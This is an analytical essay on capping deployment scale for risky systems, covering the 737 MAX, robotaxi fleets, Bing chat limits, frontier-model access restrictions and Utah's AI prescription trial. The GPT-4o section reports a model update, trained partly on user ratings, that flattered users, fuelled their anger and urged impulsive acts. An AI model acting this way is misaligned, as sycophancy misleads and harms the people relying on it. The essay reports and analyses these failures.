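A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018. That December, the FAA estimated that if Boeing never fixed the aircraft's flight-control software, there would be more than 15 further fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths during the life of the fleet, according to a 2020 report by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The FAA expected a fix by July 2019 and let the aircraft keep flying. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more in the five months after the Lion Air crash, bringing the fleet to 387. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines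 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people.

The FAA predicted that the Boeing 737 Max would have 15.4 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, according to Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019), but the same estimate implied a small risk in the short term. The committee's report gives an expected fleet of 4,800 aircraft and a life of 30 years, which makes 144,000 aircraft-years, or one crash per 9,400 aircraft-years. The fleet flew for about 115 aircraft-years between the two crashes, so the estimate implied about a 1.2% chance of another crash in that time. With the 45-year life that Marco Eagle gives, the chance would be 0.8%.

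The estimate depended on an assumption that only one pilot in 100 would respond wrongly if MCAS activated by mistake. A Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. If one pilot in ten responded wrongly, the chance of a second crash between October and March would be about 12%.

The accident record suggested a much higher risk. If the fleet grew steadily from the first deliveries in May 2017 to about 240 aircraft, it had flown roughly 175 aircraft-years by the time of the Lion Air crash. With the uniform prior from earlier, one crash in n aircraft-years gives a chance of (n/(n + m))² that the next m will pass without another. For the 115 aircraft-years that followed, that chance is 36%, which leaves a 64% chance of at least one more crash. This estimate is pessimistic because it leaves out everything engineers knew about the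 aircraft and assumes that the directive to pilots had no effect. The difference between 1.2% and 64% still shows how much the decision depended on trusting pilots to respond correctly.

Aerospace America reported that FAA administrator Steve Dickson later defended the decision by saying the agency had believed the directive was enough. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff that "pilots are part of the system".

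Two days after the second crash, an FAA engineer drafted a new analysis, which was never completed. An official noted that it implied a 25% chance of another accident within 60 days, according to the Reuters report *U.S. engineers recommended grounding Boeing 737 MAX soon after second crash*. For a fleet of 387, that is about 40 times the risk per aircraft in the December estimate.

The case also weakens the argument for trusting the development process. According to HSToday, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but there was still a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. An assessor who treated compliance as grounds for 99% confidence in the aircraft would have been badly wrong.

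### What a cap or a stopping rule would have changed

A freeze on deliveries after the Lion Air crash would have left about 240 aircraft flying, so it would have reduced exposure over the next few months by only about a quarter. A lower cap from the beginning would have reduced it more. These are the chances of a second crash between 29 October and 10 March, using the same pessimistic calculation and assuming that the first crash came after the same total amount of flying:

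| Policy | Aircraft flying after the first crash | Chance of a second crash |
|---|---|---|
| Continue deliveries | 240, rising to 387 | 64% |
| Freeze deliveries | 240 | 56% |
| Cap the fleet at 100 from the start | 100 | 32% |
| Ground the fleet | 0 | 0% |

In November 2018, Ethiopian Airlines received the aircraft that later crashed, so a freeze would have kept it out of service. But another aircraft with the same software could have crashed instead. A cap of 100 would also have denied airlines most of their new aircraft for years and still left a substantial risk.

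A stopping rule would have worked better. The FAA could have committed in advance to grounding any aircraft type after a catastrophic failure that, under the certification standard, should not be expected in the type's lifetime. Assuming 3,000 hours a year per aircraft, the 737 MAX fleet had flown about 525,000 hours before the first crash. A failure condition that met the limit of one in a billion per flight hour would have had about a 1 in 2,000 chance of occurring by then, so one crash was strong evidence of an error in the safety argument.

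The FAA also knew enough to apply such a rule. According to the committee, the FAA had already decided that Boeing would have to change the design of MCAS by the time it issued the emergency directive. Grounding the fleet then, until Boeing made the change, would have prevented the second crash four months later.

The rule for grounding aircraft has to depend on the cause of a crash. If regulators grounded an aircraft type after every fatal accident, they would often ground safe aircraft because of bad weather or a pilot's mistake. Finding the cause may take longer than it did with MCAS, so the regulator has to decide whether aircraft can fly in the meantime. In 2023 the inspector general recommended that the FAA document how it makes urgent decisions such as grounding a fleet, and the FAA agreed.

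A rule based on precursors might have been triggered even sooner, but with little time to spare. The day before the Lion Air crash, a different crew flying the same aircraft had recovered from the same malfunction. To prevent the crash, someone would have had to recognise what had happened and ground the aircraft within hours. ETOPS can use a 12-month average because a single engine shutdown rarely leads to an accident. When a precursor leads to catastrophe as easily as this one did, operations have to stop after the first occurrence.

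Fleet growth also makes a problem harder to repair. In two incidents in 2023, smoke entered a 737 MAX after an engine safety device activated. A bird strike can trigger the device and send more than a quart of oil into the aircraft's air supply, according to Hoodline's *Feds Rip FAA Over 737 MAX Engine Smoke Scare in Cockpits* (2026), a report on an inspector general's audit published in April 2026. AviationPros' *Government Watchdog Urges FAA to Address Boeing Max Engine Issue* adds that the inspector general urged the FAA to monitor how long a permanent fix would take, because the work was growing as Boeing built more aircraft. A regulator that lets an unrepaired fleet keep flying can at least require the fix on every new aircraft from a set date, so that the number awaiting repair starts to fall.

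## Fleet limits for self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the main case so far in which regulators have capped the number of running copies of an AI system. All the cars in a fleet run much the same software, so limiting the number of cars also limits the number of copies. A US federal limit covers only cars without the usual human controls. California approves self-driving cars in stages, and its regulators have restricted the size of one company's fleet and the roads another could use.

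### The 2,500-vehicle exemption

American cars must meet federal safety standards, many of which assume a human driver. A company that wants to sell or commercially operate a car without a steering wheel or pedals therefore needs an exemption from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Title 49 of the U.S. Code limits such an exemption to 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer in any 12 months. The exemption lasts up to two years, and the manufacturer can apply to renew it.

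The U.S. Congress' *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act Amendments of 1972* (1972) set the limit of 2,500 vehicles long before anyone operated a self-driving taxi (a robotaxi). The limit was for companies trying out new safety features, low-emission vehicles, or cars that were as safe overall as ordinary ones. The act contains no failure rate from which anyone could have calculated it.

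For years the limit hardly mattered, because NHTSA reviewed petitions without deciding them, according to Claims Journal's *US Agency Streamlining Self-Driving Car Exemption Reviews* (2025). General Motors applied in 2022 and later withdrew. Amazon's Zoox received the first commercial exemption for a driverless car in July 2026, according to Reason's *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026). Zoox can add 2,500 cars a year for two years. Its fleet was 105 cars at the time, according to Tolomia (2026), in *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels*, and Zoox had recalled all of them weeks earlier after one drove into a fire scene. The fleet could grow more than twentyfold before reaching the cap.

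The cap depends on a car's equipment, not on how well its software drives. NHTSA exempted Zoox from parts of eight standards, covering equipment such as wipers, mirrors and brakes, after finding the car at least as safe overall as one that complies. A self-driving car with ordinary controls needs no federal approval, so a developer can avoid the cap by keeping the steering wheel, even if nobody uses it. TechCrunch reported that Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June 2026. The cap applied to none of them.

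NHTSA also attached conditions that concern driving. Zoox must report crashes and inappropriate stops, and NHTSA can tighten the conditions or withdraw the exemption, according to Carrier Management (2026). The agency will also issue "Operational Authorizations" that may expand as the technology matures, according to its *Notice of grant of application for temporary exemption*. This is a form of evidence-triggered expansion under a fixed cap. Reason objects that oversight designed to evolve with one company's technology is hardly neutral between competitors.

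The cap may also become irrelevant. NHTSA is rewriting several of the standards, and NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* says that individual exemptions may then be unnecessary. In that case, manufacturers could build any number of cars without pedals, even if nobody had shown that a larger fleet was safe.

### From 2,500 to 90,000

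A draft bill from Brett Guthrie, chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, would raise the cap to 90,000 vehicles a year and let exemptions last five years, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*. In February 2026, Guthrie's vehicle-safety bill, H.R. 7389, still included "significant reforms" to exemptions, according to the committee's *Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade Legislative Markup on February 10, 2026* (2026). By May, the contents list of the committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026) had no section on exemptions.

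The committee then passed its bill without major provisions on self-driving cars (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles*). In mid-June, committee members still hadn't agreed on the SELF DRIVE Act, a separate bill that would require manufacturers to maintain a safety case. NHTSA was still using the 2,500 limit when it approved Zoox in July.

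No published failure rate supports either number, but it is possible to work out what each would mean. Suppose every robotaxi drives 50,000 miles a year, and take the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles from Kalra and Paddock's report:

| | 2,500 cars | 90,000 cars |
|---|---|---|
| Miles in a year | 125 million | 4.5 billion |
| Deaths at the human rate | 1.4 | 49 |
| Deaths at twice the human rate | 2.7 | 98 |

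If robotaxis are as safe as the human drivers they replace, neither fleet adds any deaths. If NHTSA approves a car that is twice as dangerous as a human driver, the smaller fleet causes about 1.4 extra deaths a year and the larger one 49. The cap limits the number of deaths from such a mistake, so its right size depends on how likely the mistake is and how soon someone would notice it.

A limit of 2,500 happens to be a reasonable size for learning about deaths. A company that put 2,500 cars on the road at the start of each year would drive 375 million miles in two years. With no deaths, the 95% upper bound would be 0.8 per 100 million miles, a little below the human rate. Even a fleet five times safer than human drivers would have only a 44% chance of no deaths over that distance, so many safe fleets would need longer to reach that bound. Raising the cap to 90,000 before the two years were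 over would allow companies to expand without this evidence.

The law also limits only the number of cars a company adds each year, not the total it runs. With renewals, a company adding 2,500 cars a year could add 25,000 in a decade. The law does not limit mileage either, although a robotaxi can drive several times as far in a year as a private car.

Congress is considering another kind of numeric limit for driverless trucks. A transport bill that passed a House committee by 62 votes to 2 in May 2026 would set up a group to recommend, among other things, how many trucks one remote worker may be responsible for. Such a limit could prevent backlogs like the one that held up Waymo's cars during the San Francisco power cut, because a company would have to hire more staff before adding vehicles.

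### California's permit stages

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether a company may carry passengers. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, 36 companies have a permit to test with a driver, six have received one to test without a driver, and only three have ever received one to deploy without a driver.

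In April 2026, the DMV adopted new rules that include stricter criteria for showing that a car is ready, standards for remote staff, and broader data reporting, according to Sierra Daily News. Emergency officials can also order a company to move its cars out of an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. Such an order temporarily caps the number of cars in that area at zero, which is useful at a fire or a shooting.

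A draft from April 2025 also set minimum test distances for each stage, 50,000 miles for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a failure puts an upper bound on the failure rate of about one per 17,000 miles. Human drivers have about one reported injury per 1.3 million miles, so a minimum like this can't show that a car injures no more people than human drivers do.

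### Halving Cruise's fleet

The clearest example of a regulator cutting a fleet already in operation involves Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On 10 August 2023, California's Public Utilities Commission voted to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. A week later, a Cruise car carrying a passenger collided with a fire engine. The next day, the state's DMV opened an investigation and asked Cruise to halve its fleet in the meantime, to at most 50 cars by day and 150 by night, and Cruise agreed.

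On the night of 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but struck her. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for deployment and driverless testing.

The smaller fleet reduced the chance of such an accident, but by less than half. If the full fleet had a 50% chance of a serious accident in those weeks, half the fleet would have had a 29% chance. The cap also didn't change how each car would respond to a person trapped beneath it. Developers are unlikely to find that fault by counting ordinary miles, because only an unusual accident would reveal it.

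The DMV also said Cruise had not initially shown it the part of the video with the dragging, but Cruise disputed this. A regulator that adjusts a cap in response to failures needs full reports of them, but the company has an incentive to leave things out. Cruise later paid a $500,000 criminal fine to resolve a Justice Department investigation. General Motors said in December 2024 that it would stop funding the robotaxi business, after investing more than $10 billion, according to a Reuters report by David Shepardson.

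### What 270 million miles can show

Waymo kept expanding, and by November 2026 it was giving more than half a million rides a week, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had.

That is more than enough driving to rule out luck. At the national rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused about 208 injuries over this distance. An 82% reduction would leave 37, and a count that low would almost never occur by chance if the true average were 208. With 37 injuries, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from about 75% to 87%. These counts are illustrative because Waymo compares crashes in the places where it drives rather than using the national rate,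 but its actual comparison should involve similarly large numbers.

It is harder to settle whether the comparison is fair. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, points out that the comparison has to allow for differences in roads, weather, drivers and the age of the cars. New cars with modern safety equipment would do better than the average car even with ordinary drivers. But only a very large bias could account for the whole 82%.

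For deaths, 270 million miles is very little. Human drivers would average 2.9 deaths over that distance, so even a record with none would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. Waymo's record isn't entirely free of deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco ran into several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. Waymo's car didn't cause the crash, but human death rates include people whose cars were standing still, so a fair comparison has to count such cases on both sides. The conclusion changes a lot with each death counted:

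| Deaths in 270 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles | Compared with human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.0 times |
| 1 | 1.8 | 1.6 times |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.1 times |
| 3 | 2.9 | 2.6 times |

Waymo probably prevents many deaths, since it prevents 82% of injury crashes, so the upper bounds don't mean that it is probably more dangerous than human drivers. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* notes that the company also claims a 95% reduction in serious crashes. But the effect on deaths is inferred from less severe crashes. To show an 82% reduction in deaths directly, Waymo would need to drive about 1.5 billion miles without a death. If its half a million weekly rides average ten miles each, the remaining distance would take almost five years.

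### The freeway ban

In May 2026, Waymo cars drove into active construction zones on freeways. The company paused its freeway rides and issued a recall. In June it told federal regulators that its cars had entered closed freeway work zones more than a dozen times. It resumed freeway service later that year.

On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California freeways on 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), a DMV spokesperson said the cars were an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering closures where people were working, despite the corrective steps taken after May. *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026) reports that the ban covers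 driverless testing as well as deployment.

Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions on Highway 101. It then paused freeway rides everywhere else it offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists those places as Phoenix, Miami and Austin. By the end of November, Waymo had issued two more recalls, one of which had no fix yet, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

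The ban is consistent with the 82% reduction, because an average over all miles can hide a high risk in a rare situation. Suppose one mile in 10,000 runs past a freeway closure, and the cars injure workers there at 100 times the normal rate for human drivers. Those miles would add only 1% of the human rate to the total, so the overall reduction would fall from 82% to 81%.

Koopman calls such patterns "risk hot spots" and gives driving into closed construction areas as an example. He proposes that a self-driving car should meet several limits at once, including one on the risk to any particular group, so that a good average can't make up for a danger to road workers. A separate record of freeway closures makes sense for the same reason. Salako and Muhammad analyse failures within one "operational slice" at a time, such as daytime driving through dry city intersections with one version of the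 software.

The lack of injuries is also weak reassurance. There were at least 16 incursions, with more than a dozen by June and three in November. Even if none hurt anyone, the chance of an injury per incursion could be as high as 17%. This estimate assumes the incursions were independent, but three cars entered the same closure, which suggests a shared fault. The incursions are precursors, like the engine shutdowns that aviation regulators count, and they gave the DMV a reason to act before anyone was injured.

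### Why the DMV restricted roads instead of cars

Halving Waymo's fleet would have roughly halved incursions. Banning the fleet from freeways ends incursions there and leaves the city service running. If Waymo's figures are right, a smaller fleet would also have led to more injuries. Over five million miles a week, human drivers would injure about 3.9 people at the national rate, while Waymo's cars would injure about 0.7. Moving half of those rides to human drivers would add about 1.6 injuries a week.

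California can also easily restrict which roads a company uses, because its permits already specify where and under what conditions the company may drive. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* describes a DMV approval from November 2025 that added San Diego, Sacramento and a new vehicle model. The DMV can withdraw approval for one type of road in the same way.

Restricting particular roads or manoeuvres works when regulators know which conditions cause the failures. In August 2023 the DMV was still investigating Cruise and had less basis for singling out a road or manoeuvre. Reducing the size of the whole fleet was a reasonable way to limit the damage while it investigated. The dragging in October would have been hard to prevent by restricting roads, since it began with another driver's collision on a city street.

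The DMV will lift Waymo's ban when the company shows that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no date. Waymo's cars repeatedly entered closures after the first fix, so a few weeks without another incursion shouldn't be enough. If the DMV wanted 95% confidence that a car enters fewer than one in 10,000 of the closures it meets, Waymo's cars would have to pass 30,000 closures without entering any. Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it can collect some of that evidence without exposing road workers to a driverless car. Each time a specialist had to steer away from a closure would count as a failure.

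## Limits that AI developers and governments have used

Whether the DMV lifts Waymo's freeway ban depends on how reliably the company's cars handle closures. Limits on chatbots and other AI services have usually had vaguer conditions. When Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot in February 2023, it said only that it would explore raising the limit as it received feedback.

### Five turns with Bing

In February, Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine for people it admitted from a waitlist. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or slip into a tone the company hadn't intended. Some people had chatted with it for two hours. On 17 February, Microsoft limited everyone to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply.

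Microsoft knew roughly how much the limit would restrict use. According to its post *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns, and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Microsoft gave no failure rate. Its evidence was "a handful of cases" that internal testing wouldn't typically find, according to *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions*, published a few days later.

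Bing's session limit worked by lowering the failure rate. If the misbehaviour needs 15 turns to develop, a five-turn limit prevents it however many people use the service. The daily limit did little to prevent it, because Bing cleared the conversation at the end of each session.

Microsoft then raised both limits quickly:

| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
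| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 7 March | 8 | 120 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 31 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft also raised Bing Chat's daily limit to 100 turns on 24 February, according to Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns as Microsoft continues to expand its limits*. Microsoft made the first increase because users wanted longer chats. For the 8 March increase, an executive cited "steady progress with quality of experience", as quoted in Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* (2023).

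The increase to 20 turns mattered most because it allowed sessions as long as those that had caused trouble. From then on, users' protection depended on whatever the engineers had changed in the meantime. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023) reports that Microsoft tested this increase first. If such a test had covered 3,000 sessions of 20 turns without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would have been one in 1,000 sessions.

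The waitlist separately capped the number of users. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) explains that the waitlist gave the company time to see how people used and misused the chatbot before a broader release. According to Okemwa's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (2023), Microsoft dropped the waitlist about a month before the June increase. So the number of users and the length of their conversations grew during the same spring, which would have made it harder to tell which change had caused any new problem.

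### A small trial that measured the wrong thing

In April 2025, OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, on a small number of users before releasing it to everyone. Such a test is the usual first stage of a gradual rollout, but this one did not reveal a problem that became obvious within days of the full release.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update did well in tests on prepared questions. Results also looked good in the small trial, where the company compared the old and new versions by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between replies, and how they used the service. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the test and trial results.

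The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its release process didn't test how often the model flattered people or agreed with them when it shouldn't. User ratings couldn't replace that test, because people often like being agreed with. The update had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, so the trial partly measured something the model had been trained to maximise.

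A bigger trial with the same measurements would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion. In the earlier formula for unnoticed failures, p ≤ 3/(dn), the detection rate d was close to zero, so increasing the trial size n would not have made the bound useful.

The right measurement would have needed very little data. If the model flattered someone inappropriately in one conversation in 20, a person checking 60 conversations for such flattery would have had a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

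A cap could still have limited the damage. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Limiting the update to 1% of them for the same few days would have exposed around 5 million. OpenAI might not have noticed the problem at that scale, since its small trial had missed it.

OpenAI responded by adding tests for this kind of flattery, called sycophancy, to its release process. It also said it would block launches over behaviour problems even when trials with users looked good, and in some cases would let volunteers try a model before launch and give direct feedback. These changes improve the decision about whether to launch, but they don't set how many people should get an update on the first day. OpenAI's later replay method could measure such behaviour before release, provided someone thinks to look for it.

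### Access for trusted customers

In 2026, developers and the US government restricted several new models to chosen customers or kept them from the public, mostly because the models might help people attack computer systems. The first was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which the company gave to selected organisations in April so that they could secure their software (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026).

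| What was restricted | Who had access | What ended the restriction or would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | Selected organisations | Anthropic released a similar model with more safeguards in June |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | About 20 approved customers | OpenAI expected a wider release "in the coming weeks" |
| Gemini 4 Argon (September) | Not the general public | Google withheld it "for now" |
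| Anthropic's new frontier models (November) | No general release | Better filters against misuse |

*The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government asked for the limit on GPT-5.6 and approved access "customer by customer", as OpenAI's chief executive told staff. The number of approved customers comes from *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product…* (ABC News, 2026). The Gemini restriction was Google's own decision, according to *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (AFP, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the November pause in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

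Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June but took them offline within days to comply with a government directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. The models returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

These restrictions reduce misuse by admitting fewer people and by choosing people who are less likely to attack anyone. Suppose one in 10,000 members of the public is a would-be attacker, compared with one in a million staff at vetted companies. Giving access to a million members of the public would then admit an expected 100 attackers, and giving it to 20 vetted companies with 1,000 staff each would admit an expected 0.02. That is 5,000 times fewer, because there are 50 times fewer people and each is 100 times less likely to be an attacker.

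Vetting customers does not prevent accidents. An agent that occasionally deletes the wrong files will do so for a trustworthy customer too, so only the factor of 50 applies. That factor disappears if each employee runs the model for 50 times as many hours as an ordinary user. A limit of twenty customers also sets no maximum on queries or running copies.

A clean record among trusted customers is also weak evidence that a public release would be safe, since hardly any of them were trying to misuse the model. Anthropic's condition of better filters rightly targets misuse, but it would be easier to check with a pass mark, such as 300 skilled testers each attacking the filters for a week and all failing.

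Restricting access to an AI system can make its later release safer if the selected organisations use the time to fix software flaws that attackers could otherwise exploit. The restriction could end once they have repaired a set share of the known serious flaws.

The benefit of restricting a model also depends on which other models attackers can use. ABC News reported that Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of Fable and found no risks that other public models, including Chinese ones, didn't already pose. If Stamos is right, restricting Fable had little effect on attackers and deprived defenders of a useful tool. A restriction achieves the most when a model is well ahead of freely available ones, and less as they catch up.

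### Utah's 250 prescriptions

Utah has come closer to setting numeric limits that rise in stages. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive a rule for one company, and it has let Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. The AI can only renew medicines that a clinician has already prescribed, and it can't change a dose or handle controlled substances. The list of permitted medicines originally had 192 entries and is now slightly shorter.

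The original terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC*, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. They set out three phases:

- For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every renewal afterwards.
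- From then on, physicians review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The agreement lists what the company must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but gives no pass marks.

The state has since made the first phase stricter. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and only with the office's approval. In January, Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) had already described a threshold of 250 per drug class. The agreement sorts its medicines into nine classes. If those are the groups, physicians will check 2,250 prescriptions in the first phase instead of 250, which would have averaged about 28 per class.

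This is what different numbers of reviews would show if physicians found no serious errors:

| Reviewed renewals | 95% upper bound on the rate of serious errors | Errors in the next 10,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 10% | 1,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |
| 2,250 | 0.13% | 13 |

Finding no serious errors in 250 cases is enough to rule out a system that is often dangerous, but not one that makes a serious error in one of every 100 renewals. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a test of 250 cases would have only a 2.5% chance of including an error.

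Switching from counting patients to counting prescriptions weakens the evidence a little. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that many patients come back almost immediately for a second or third renewal (*Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*). If 250 prescriptions came from 100 people, and the AI's errors depended on the person (for example, because it misinterpreted someone's kidney disease), the upper bound would be 3% instead of 1.2%.

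### What Utah's physicians found

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, about the rest. A second physician then reviewed those cases. For 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two physicians thought renewal was appropriate.

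A disagreement isn't necessarily a dangerous error. About three months into the trial, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and the worst disagreements were rated "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The lack of incidents is weak evidence of how the AI would perform alone, because a physician had to authorise every renewal. The risk ratings are better evidence because they concern what the AI would have done.

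Utah has set numeric pass marks for a second company, Legion, whose AI renews prescriptions for psychiatric medicines. Physicians must agree with it in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy. That allows at most four disagreements in the first phase and nine in the second.

| True rate of disagreement | Chance of passing the first phase |
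|---|---|
| 1% | 89% |
| 2% | 44% |
| 3% | 13% |

The first mark would stop most systems with a 3% failure rate, but also about one in nine with a 1% rate.

Doctronic's results would not have met it on either figure, 91% or 97%. But the comparison may understate how well the AI performed, because physicians also disagree. In most of the cases where the first physician wanted more information, the second thought it unnecessary. If a single physician questions 6% of renewals that a colleague would accept, even a faultless system will score about 94%. A regulator that uses agreement as its trigger should first measure how often two physicians agree on the same cases.

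The AI also erred towards caution. Physicians thought that 31% of the cases it passed to them, or about 9% of all requests, didn't need to be passed on. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the state's AI office calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could tune the system to approve more. That would change the system the physicians had been checking, so the count of 250 should start again for any medicines affected. TechTarget also reports a similar worry from Michelle Mello of Stanford, that companies can alter an accepted tool without facing the same scrutiny again.

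### Objections to the trial

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the trial. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good reason to continue the first phase, but it doesn't apply to later phases.

*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary first published in JAMA Health Forum, objects that the system was deployed with little prior evidence and no plan for an independent evaluation. Doctronic's proposal had relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations in which its AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Urgent care is a different task from renewing prescriptions, and the company's founders were among the study's authors. Utah has since begun an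 independent review of the trial's data.

The later phases will provide less evidence per renewal. Fierce Healthcare reported that Doctronic would check 10% of cases in the second phase, but the signed agreement requires review of all renewals for the next 1,000 patients. With one renewal per patient, a 10% sample would mean 100 reviews. If those reviews found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 3%, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 renewals were reviewed and no errors were found.

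If the AI made ten serious errors in 100,000 renewals in the third phase, reviewers would see at most one on average. The state would depend on pharmacists and patients to report the others. The agreement sets the share of renewals to check in this phase but doesn't cap the total number of renewals. A developer or regulator could set a cap by working backwards from the harm it would accept before a review.

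Seven months into the partnership, the trial was still in its first phase. The slow pace does less harm than a delay usually would, because patients can still get their medicine while physicians check the AI's work. The main burden is on the physicians' time. Few AI services could copy this approach, since no company can have a professional read billions of chatbot replies before sending them, but it suits tasks where each decision is valuable and can wait a few hours.

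### Safety frameworks and user thresholds

Three leading developers have frameworks for severe risks: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The 2025 versions base their requirements on what a model can do. If tests show that a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the developer has to strengthen its safeguards before releasing it. OpenAI's framework lists restricting access to trusted users as one possible safeguard.

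None of these versions links the number of users, queries or running copies to a measured failure rate. A model with adequate safeguards can be released to a thousand people or a billion. But if the safeguards let through one dangerous answer in every 100 million queries, a service that handles a million queries a day will give a dangerous answer about once every 100 days, while a service that handles 2.5 billion will give 25 a day.

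A reasonable defence of this approach is that if one dangerous answer could lead to a catastrophe, a cap only postpones it, so the safeguards have to be good enough for full-scale use from the start. But the developer still has to compare the failure rate with the expected number of queries to know whether the safeguards are good enough. The numbers in Amodei's November announcement are lengths of time, including a delay of at least six weeks before training the next model and a 14-day wait before using each new model for research into more capable ones.

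Government rules on staged release can also lack numeric limits. In Australia, *Statement 35* of the government's AI standard requires agencies to phase in new systems. It suggests starting with a subset of users or a share of traffic, but doesn't specify how large the first group should be or what failure rate would allow expansion to the next group.

European law uses user counts to trigger duties, but not to cap use. Under the EU's Digital Services Act (2022), an online platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess the risks it poses to society, reduce them and pay for independent audits. The European Commission put Bing in this category in April 2023, while Microsoft was still raising the turn limits on Bing's chatbot.

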